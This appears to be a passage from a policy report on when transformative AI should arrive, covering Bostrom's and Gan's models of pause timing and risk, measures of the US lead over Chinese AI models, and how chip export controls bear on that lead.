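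Tests can also help decide how long the pause should last. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the AGI is, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by a fifth. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. When AGI is five years away and Phase 1 progress is 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. Bostrom notes that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

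### If the pause doesn't happen

Hurrying through Phase 1 makes sense in this model because a productive pause follows. Without that pause, hurrying sacrifices preparation time for little benefit. A rough calculation with Bostrom's figures, counting only expected years of life and ignoring discounting and his other refinements, shows how much the pause matters. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and AGI is five years away by default.

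| | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, then a 1.3-year pause | 26% | about 1,000 |
| AGI in 5 years, then a 1.3-year pause | 20% | about 960 |
| AGI now, no pause | 50% | 700 |
| AGI in 5 years, no pause | 39% | about 760 |

Getting AGI now adds about 40 years to life expectancy if the pause is certain, but takes away about 60 if there will be no pause. Assuming the pause is equally likely at both dates, getting AGI now is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause is above about 60 percent. Even then, it raises the risk that everyone dies, and it is worthwhile only because the calculation places a low value on people not yet born.

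Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A 1.3-year pause would outlast such a lead, so it would need competitors' agreement or a government order.

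A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also push the work into military programmes or continue after it had served its purpose. An international ban would avoid some of these problems, but it would need a strong enforcement system, which might itself become oppressive, and the ban could become permanent. Countries might also cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A pause that came too early might convince people that pausing is pointless and make them less willing to do it when it would help most.

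For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Some of his worries also apply to hurrying. A government that spends years telling companies and voters that speed is vital may find it hard to halt development when AGI arrives. That would make a pause less likely after a hurried Phase 1 than after a slow one, and raise the 60 percent threshold.

### Objections to the standard

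Most criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has been that it leaves out future generations. One reader tested how much this matters by rebuilding the paper's basic timing model and assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect everyone who comes after them. With a 20 percent starting risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. When the reader assumed that people would give up half of their life expectancy, every case in the paper's basic table called for a delay of at least 28 years.

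The advice to launch soon therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight, not just on giving present people priority. Bostrom replied to his critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one part of a more plausible position that is worth working out separately. The other standard in his paper is impersonal and counts all possible future generations. He had shown in 2003 that, by this standard, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

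The reader who rebuilt the timing model also restated the 97 percent figure. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple comparison therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people in exchange for very long lives for the rest. The reader thought that nearly everyone would refuse the second bargain, and that the first is worse because it may leave no one to carry on. Bostrom replied that the simple comparison was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that many people care about equal outcomes, and the two bargains differ in that respect.

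Even within the person-affecting view, people want more than years of good life. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on the paper, pointed out that they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense to them. Others objected that Bostrom's calculations include only death and a long, good life, when AI could also leave many people in permanent servitude, which is worse than death. If such outcomes are likely and safety work reduces their likelihood, the best wait is longer. The calculations also assume that everyone gets the full gain in lifespan. If only the rich received the treatments, most people would bear the risk from AI without living longer.

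Bostrom also examines ways to live longer without superintelligence. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the best pause in his immediate-AGI scenario with a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. A more dangerous world would shorten the best pause. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the medical breakthrough is, but he thinks it is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, so someone with a baseline of 2050 should take it more seriously than someone with a baseline of 2030.

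### The value of a month

Bostrom's calculations put the whole AI risk into the moment of launch. Gan spreads it over takeoff, so that AI creates both state and step risk. In his model, a company's existing system can cause a catastrophe in any month that it is in use, and training a stronger one brings a further danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both. The danger per month is

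[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is the level of capability, h is the hazard of having a system at that level, and k is the hazard of each step up from it. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies all later hazards by 0.36.

If progress is slower, people know more about safety when AI reaches each level of capability, but AI also spends more months at each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of takeoff. Cumulative hazard H is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

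His main case assumes that the 18-month takeoff carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. He also takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, and he treats it as a scenario, not an estimate. An extra month then reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083, which lowers the probability from 75 to about 73 percent.

The value of slowing down can also be negative. If people learned nothing from safety research, each extra month would only prolong their exposure to danger, so slowing down would do harm whatever the current pace. Slowing down also does harm if the hazard is constant, all of it comes from systems already in use, and knowledge grows at a steady rate. A month's delay then adds a month of danger at the end without preventing any of the earlier danger.

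More productive safety research can make preparation time less valuable. In Gan's main case, as safety research becomes more productive, the value of a month first rises, then falls because less danger is left to remove. Bostrom gets a similar result when fast safety progress leads to a short wait.

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calculates how the value of a one-month pause depends on when it starts. A pause at the beginning of takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The value declines for later pauses and becomes negative at month 15.9. If the company moves its research computing into safety work during the pause, the initial reduction is 0.255 and a pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing to serve customers, safety learning runs at half the usual speed and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

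These results seem to contradict Bostrom, who thinks a pause is most valuable just before full deployment. The two differ partly because they mean different things by a pause. Gan's company keeps using its latest system, which is dangerous by month 16, while Bostrom's developers study theirs under controlled conditions before releasing it widely. The other reason is that Gan assumes a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge throughout takeoff, while Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once AGI exists. According to the companion paper, a rising rate of learning could reverse its result.

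Someone planning a late pause should therefore ask whether the developer would also stop using the system inside the company, and whether safety researchers learn faster from stronger models. If neither is true, the pause should come earlier. Gan's model shows that even a cautious authority needs more than a general preference for going slowly, though it can't determine whether takeoff should start in 2030 or 2045. Competing companies have further reasons to hurry.

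### Does an earlier start make takeoff smoother?

In 2023, Altman and others argued from overhang that an earlier start makes for a gentler takeoff. If AI that can do AI research arrives while computing is still expensive, its owners can run only a limited number of copies and experiments. If it arrives later, they can run many more from the first day.

Gan's equations give rough numbers for this. If a software discovery lets takeoff begin a year early, companies have a quarter of the computing they would have had a year later, because the stock of chips doubles every six months in his model. Research then starts at half the speed, and takeoff lasts 26.6 months instead of 18, so it ends only 3.4 months early. People have a year less to prepare before takeoff and 8.6 months more during it.

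On these assumptions, the overhang argument is right that an earlier start slows takeoff, but a slower takeoff isn't necessarily safer. If safety knowledge grows at the same rate before and during takeoff, the early start is worse in both respects that Gan considers, because AI reaches every level of capability earlier, when people know less, and stays at each level longer. The early start can help only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Dividing the 12 months lost by the 8.6 gained gives a break-even ratio of about 1.4, before allowing for the longer exposure. That is well below some of the ratios people guessed in 2023.

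The result changes if takeoff comes sooner because there are more chips. Suppose governments subsidise new factories, and companies reach the same amount of computing a year sooner. Takeoff would begin with as many chips as before and last the same 18 months, so it would start and end a year early. If the factories also kept the stock of chips doubling every five months instead of six, takeoff would shrink to under 17 months. People would then lose time before takeoff and during it, which is a loss however the two are weighted. The overhang argument fails for chip subsidies, new factories and better chip designs because they all add to the hardware that could feed a sudden jump.

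Larger budgets can have either effect. A company that spends more on chips that would otherwise sit idle, or do less useful work, uses up an overhang. Once AI companies already buy most of the advanced chips that factories can make, more spending mainly pays for new factories. Success in software can also lead to new factories, since impressive systems attract investors who pay for more chips. The 8.6 months gained in the software example are therefore close to an upper limit for a discovery of that kind under Gan's assumptions.

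The argument applies well to acceleration caused by ending a pause early, provided chip-makers kept producing during the pause. Bostrom lists continued improvement in hardware and algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire, because progress could be explosive once the pause ended. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody can then control it.

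The baseline date matters here as well, because the growth of computing is unlikely to stay this fast for decades. Suppose that by the 2040s the stock of chips doubles only every four years, and that takeoff at the default date would still last 18 months. Starting a year early would then lengthen takeoff by about a month and a half, so the early start would break even only if a month during takeoff were worth eight times as much as a month before it.

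## Measuring the US lead over China and how it has moved

Companies in either the United States or China could develop transformative AI first, so the effect of an earlier arrival depends partly on which country is ahead and by how much. Bostrom's calculations leave this out because they assume an authority with no rivals. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, mostly because people measure different things.

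### Months behind on a capability index

The most common measure is the raw lead, which is how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. It differs from catch-up time, which is how long China would take to draw level if American companies halted.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates the raw lead from an index that combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring Chinese model and measures the time since the leading American model was last no more than one point better. From 2023 to December 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American companies made every model that held the top score.

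Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, from the one that scored just below it, or from a smooth line through all the scores, which scaling01 prefers. The choice can change the result by months. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6's lag was therefore more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, but five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

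The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams, which assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The estimated ability was 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

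DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them use questions the public can't see. In competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the hidden tests, it scored 46 percent against 79 in solving abstract puzzles and 44 percent against 78 in rewriting programs in another programming language.

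DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, but according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Public scores can therefore overstate the abilities of American models too, and hidden tests give a fairer comparison.

### Level on some tasks and far behind on others

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, puts the remaining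 gap at a couple of weeks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattacks than the best American models. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The best American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their choosing on the target, while Kimi K3 never did so. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what ordinary users can get them to do.

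Earlier results from UK AISI suggested that Chinese models were catching up in this field. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute as putting two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model 4.3 months older. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (Semafor, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), later said its next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Like DeepSeek's two-month figure, this is a company's claim about its own product.

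None of these tests directly measures how well a model could automate AI research. But research involves long chains of steps and unfamiliar problems, so the results on hidden tests and long cyberattacks are better evidence about who would reach transformative AI first than a ranking for website design.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage of the score, which makes it look smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 percent in October 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Scores there can't go above 100, so models bunch together as they improve. Measured by points lost, DeepSeek's model did 14 percent worse, losing 18.9 points to Anthropic's 16.6. Stanford University's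 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), says the gap has "effectively closed" and gives Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7 percent in March. In April, CAISI found an eight-month lag. Both can be right, because a small difference in score can take many months to make up.

A change in method can also alter the measured gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By late November, after Artificial Analysis changed its method, the scores were 65 for the United States and 47 for China, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Newer American models may account for part of the difference, but the two gaps aren't on the same scale. Ahmed also reports a recent Epoch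 figure that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. He writes that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models and rent advanced chips.

### Open models and copied models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. People often treat this gap as the American lead over China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

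The lag of open-weight models can differ from the lag of Chinese models, however. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, so for a while one of China's best models didn't count as open. American companies also publish open models, and Meta's Llama series was the industry standard until Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. When the best open model is American, the open-weight lag doesn't measure China's position. Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over nearly the same period, though differences in method may explain part of the gap.

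The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule, under which Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. On average the open models were eight points behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't release all their best models.

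Copying can also make the American lead look smaller than the gap in what each country's companies can do on their own. A company can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Suppose a Chinese company would need 12 months to match an American model through its own research, but only six by copying. The measured lead would be six months, and it would grow toward 12 if American companies prevented copying or kept their best models to themselves. Copying can't take the Chinese company past the American frontier, but as long as it continues, six months is the right estimate of how soon China would have an equally good model.

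Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Chan's (2026) congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says that Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Chan argues that distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies have published real innovations. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests and would give a copier few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have just put less work into those skills.

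### Computing power, concentration and adoption

A country's share of computing power helps forecast how good its future models will be. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose takeoff figures Gan used, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries had 10 percent. The group expected these shares to change little through 2027.

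In the group's scenario, China has a fifth as many chips as the United States but is only three to six months behind through 2028, partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies. Google had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world's chips in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The largest American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the largest Chinese one, rather than five times as many.

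So far, Chinese companies don't seem to have joined forces in this way. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having dozens of companies lets China try more ideas without depending on any one company to succeed, but it also spreads a small supply of chips more thinly.

The lead also stays small because knowledge spreads between companies. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and learn from using rival models. It thinks this explains why no large American or Chinese company is more than about a year ahead of the others.

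China may do better on a separate measure, adoption, which is how widely AI is used in an economy, a government or an army. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are less interested in reaching AGI than in using AI in factories, hospitals and government services. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on one of them, Qwen, for customer service. But download counts leave out most of the best American models, which can't be downloaded, and American companies earn far more from their models. Neither downloads nor revenue measures how much work AI does in each country.

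### How the lead has moved since 2023

Epoch's index offers a test of the 2023 commenter's claim that American companies led China by several years. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch's scores begin only in January 2023, so they don't show how old the American models were that Chinese companies could match then. The raw lead may have been longer than 14 months, but if it was several years, China made up most of it very quickly.

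| When | What was behind | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | 14 months |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese models, still below OpenAI's o3 (Epoch AI) | about 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Best open models (Epoch AI) | 4 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | Open models on cyber tasks (UK AISI, quoted by Clark) | 4 to 7 months |
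| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Epoch, reported by Ahmed) | 6 to 7 months |

David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, gave a similar range of six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

"Several years" was probably an overstatement when the commenter wrote it, and was certainly wrong by the spring of 2024. The lead has also shrunk, from 14 months to about eight by the end of 2025. It shrank unevenly, since Epoch measured a gap of only four months at some point in those three years. The figures for 2026 show no clear trend, and the differences between them could easily be due to how the lead was measured.

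The 14-month US lead that Epoch measured weakens the 2023 view that China mattered much less with a ten-year baseline than with a 30-year one. If China starts three years behind, it has to make up 36 months in 120 to draw level in ten years, so its companies must advance 30 percent faster than American ones. Over 30 years, 10 percent faster is enough. If China starts 14 months behind, it can draw level in ten years by advancing about 12 percent faster. China therefore mattered almost as much with a ten-year baseline and a 14-month lead as it would have with a 30-year baseline and a three-year lead.

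The baseline still matters, but over shorter periods. If the lead is seven months at the end of 2026, China would have to advance 58 percent faster than the US to catch up by the end of 2027, but only 6 or 7 percent faster to catch up by the end of 2035. China may not be faster at all. For most of 2025, its companies had not surpassed o3, which OpenAI released that April. Whether they can advance a few percent faster for a decade depends on chip independence (China's ability to make advanced AI chips in quantity without foreign equipment), as well as on electricity, talent, money and industry.

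### Electricity, talent, capital and industry

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. It is also adding capacity much faster. Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. If those plants run at a fifth of their capacity on average, they will produce about 950 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the 426 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

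China's electricity supply hasn't so far given it the lead, because it has too few advanced chips to use the power. Qian and the AI Futures Project both argue that chips are the tighter limit. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, but that matters little to a company building a data centre, which depends on how much power it can get at one site and how soon. If China can make enough chips in the 2030s, its ability to build power stations quickly will become an advantage. The AI Futures Project concedes that both energy and chip manufacturing would favour China if AI begins rapidly improving itself in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028.

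China has four times the population of the United States and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. It produces 41 percent of the top AI papers, according to a summary of Stanford's index by Caixin Global (2026). But many of its best researchers work in America. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments.

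The AI Futures Project argues that having two to four times as much talent would barely matter. In its takeoff model, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, with each as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster, because they run short of computing power for experiments. But its conclusion doesn't follow very well from its own numbers. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, those figures imply that doubling the number adds about 38 percent and quadrupling it adds about 90 percent. A fixed power may be the wrong rule, and China's shortage of chips would reduce the gain. Still, even a tenth of the 90 percent gain, sustained for ten years, would be enough to close a seven-month gap if nothing else changed.

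Qian also considers whether China has more useful data. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and services such as WeChat keep their users' posts from outside companies, so Chinese and American developers train on much the same material. Progress increasingly depends on specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy. Data therefore gives China no clear advantage at either a near or distant date.

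The United States has far more capital for AI than China. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. China's $138 billion national venture capital fund for AI-powered robots and other priorities is much smaller. The American advantage is less certain against a distant baseline, because investors may stop funding such large projects if AI earns less than they expect. China's government could keep spending for longer, though Chinese AI companies face a price war and, in Bloomberg Intelligence's view, may not make a profit until 2030.

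Industrial capacity matters most if AI changes the world through robots and factories. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It and its competitors can draw on China's suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric motors. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and make some of the best software for robots, but may struggle to manufacture on the same scale.

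Electricity and industrial capacity are the two of these factors that most clearly favour China as the time horizon grows longer. Talent may also shift in China's favour if Chinese companies get enough computing power to keep their best researchers at home. Money still favours the United States, though this is less predictable for the 2040s than for 2027.

The United States could also use the extra years to respond. Chan recommends faster permits and grid-connection decisions for power plants and data centres, and more transformers and high-voltage equipment. He also wants the government to give university researchers more computing power. Most of this would come too late for AI that arrives in 2027, but much of it could be in place by 2035. American companies can afford a large share of the construction, and the country can recruit researchers from around the world if it lets them in. The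 pace required is daunting, because China has added as much generating capacity in the past four years as the entire American grid. But American data centres need only a small part of that, so the United States could keep them supplied without matching China.

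## How chip supply ties the lead to the date

China's power stations and factories will help it develop transformative AI only if it has enough chips. In 2026, nearly all the best AI chips come from companies in the United States and allied countries, and China can't yet make comparable ones in quantity. The United States has a much better chance of leading if transformative AI arrives before China can make such chips in quantity than if it arrives afterwards. Anyone who argues that earlier arrival would protect the American lead therefore needs to estimate when China will be able to make enough of these chips itself.

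### Who makes the chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a pattern onto a silicon wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. South Korean companies dominate that market.

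Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and relies on SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer, to produce them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints a layer in several passes to get finer lines. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so SMIC gets fewer chips from each machine and throws more of them away. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to start about 3.5 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of usable ones.

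### What the United States restricts

The first Trump administration stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In October 2022, the Biden administration banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. A January 2025 rule would have extended licensing to more than 100 countries, but the second Trump administration dropped it that May.

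Policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia may send China no more than half as many H200s as it sells to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which are subject to a 25 percent tariff as they pass through the country.

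Chinese companies also got American computing power without a licence. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented computing in other countries made up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Renting was legal because the controls covered chip sales, not use over the internet. On smuggling, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

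In November 2026, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. It probably won't stop all access. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to look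 for computing power in places like Japan or Kazakhstan.

These measures take effect at different speeds. A data centre that already rents computing to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence. A ban on selling chips takes longer to matter, because a company needs a year or two to install new chips and train a model on them. Restrictions on lithography machines take about five years, by one chip policy specialist's estimate, because they first affect how many chips a factory can make and only later the models that run on those chips. If AI fully automates AI research in 2028, a new restriction on machines would come too late to affect who reaches that point first, but the rule on renting could still affect it.

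### When China could make its own

In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China might make significant quantities of advanced chips at home in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls badly, or in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to key equipment and components. The group said chip manufacturing would favour China in the 2030s, which concedes more than its own forecasts require. With strict enforcement, AI that began rapidly improving itself in 2033 would still do so years before China could make those chips in quantity.

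Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect independence before 2030. Heffernan reports that Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's B300 does roughly seven times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together and using more electricity, which China has plenty of. The number of chips Huawei can get is therefore a bigger problem than the quality of each one.

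Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which found that Huawei's output would have 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures compare only the two companies' new chips, so they greatly understate China's total supply, which also includes older, rented and smuggled chips and those of other Chinese designers.

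The Epoch AI analysis that Heffernan cites identifies memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the output is usable. CXMT has also started making small amounts of HBM3E, an improved version, so the gap may close faster than the production problems suggest.

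Lithography is the hardest part to replace. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, announced a machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but no factory has yet put it to use. It is a DUV machine, so an EUV machine is much further off. China still buys DUV machines from ASML, which expects the country to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. SMIC could use ASML's machines to make far more chips in the next few years, but China would still depend on Dutch equipment and people to maintain it. A forecaster should therefore say whether a date refers to plentiful Chinese chips or to chips made without foreign equipment. Plentiful chips could come years earlier, and they matter more for the lead unless the United States and its allies cut off the machines.

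### Controls as a bet on the date

In *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, Sehgal and Harrison (2025) describe the chip export controls as a gamble on when transformative AI will arrive. If it comes within five years, American companies could use their advantage in computing to secure a lasting lead. If it takes at least ten, the controls may weaken American chipmakers, who lose revenue they could have spent on research, and push China to build its own chip industry. Sehgal and Harrison, who write for the research arm of a venture capital firm, think AGI is unlikely soon. They recommend selling China older chips, arguing that Chinese companies with enough computing feel less pressure to develop alternatives.

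Chipmakers and their suppliers make the same case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, warns that slow licensing forces countries to work around American technology until rival suppliers emerge. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says his company held close to 100 percent of the Chinese market for almost 30 years because China trusted it would have access. Counterspin's *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions* quotes his warning that completely frustrating a country invites it to "double down or triple down on development." All three run companies that earn more if the controls are loose, so their forecasts need independent support.

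Anthropic makes the opposite bet, and it also has an interest in the result, since it competes with Chinese companies and accuses them of copying its models. It expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and its paper describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has stopped the smuggling, renting and copying. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the newest of them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open or relaxed its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI than the United States does because its economy and army adopt it faster.

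Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing grows over time. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and as AI takes over more of the research, the number of chips will also determine how much research gets done. But its paper doesn't show how it derives a lead of 12 to 24 months from this advantage. The AI Futures Project expected a fivefold national advantage to give a lead of only three to six months. A larger advantage should give a longer lead, but nobody has shown that it would reach a year or two by 2028.

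The paper's scenarios also stop at 2028, when a chip restriction still has its full effect and Chinese factories can't yet replace the chips it blocks. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 could accept everything Anthropic says about 2028 and still doubt that the lead would last that long.

### Does denying chips now slow China down?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States stops chip smuggling and foreign rentals and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the ratio of the computing power the United States would have to the computing power Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

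| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

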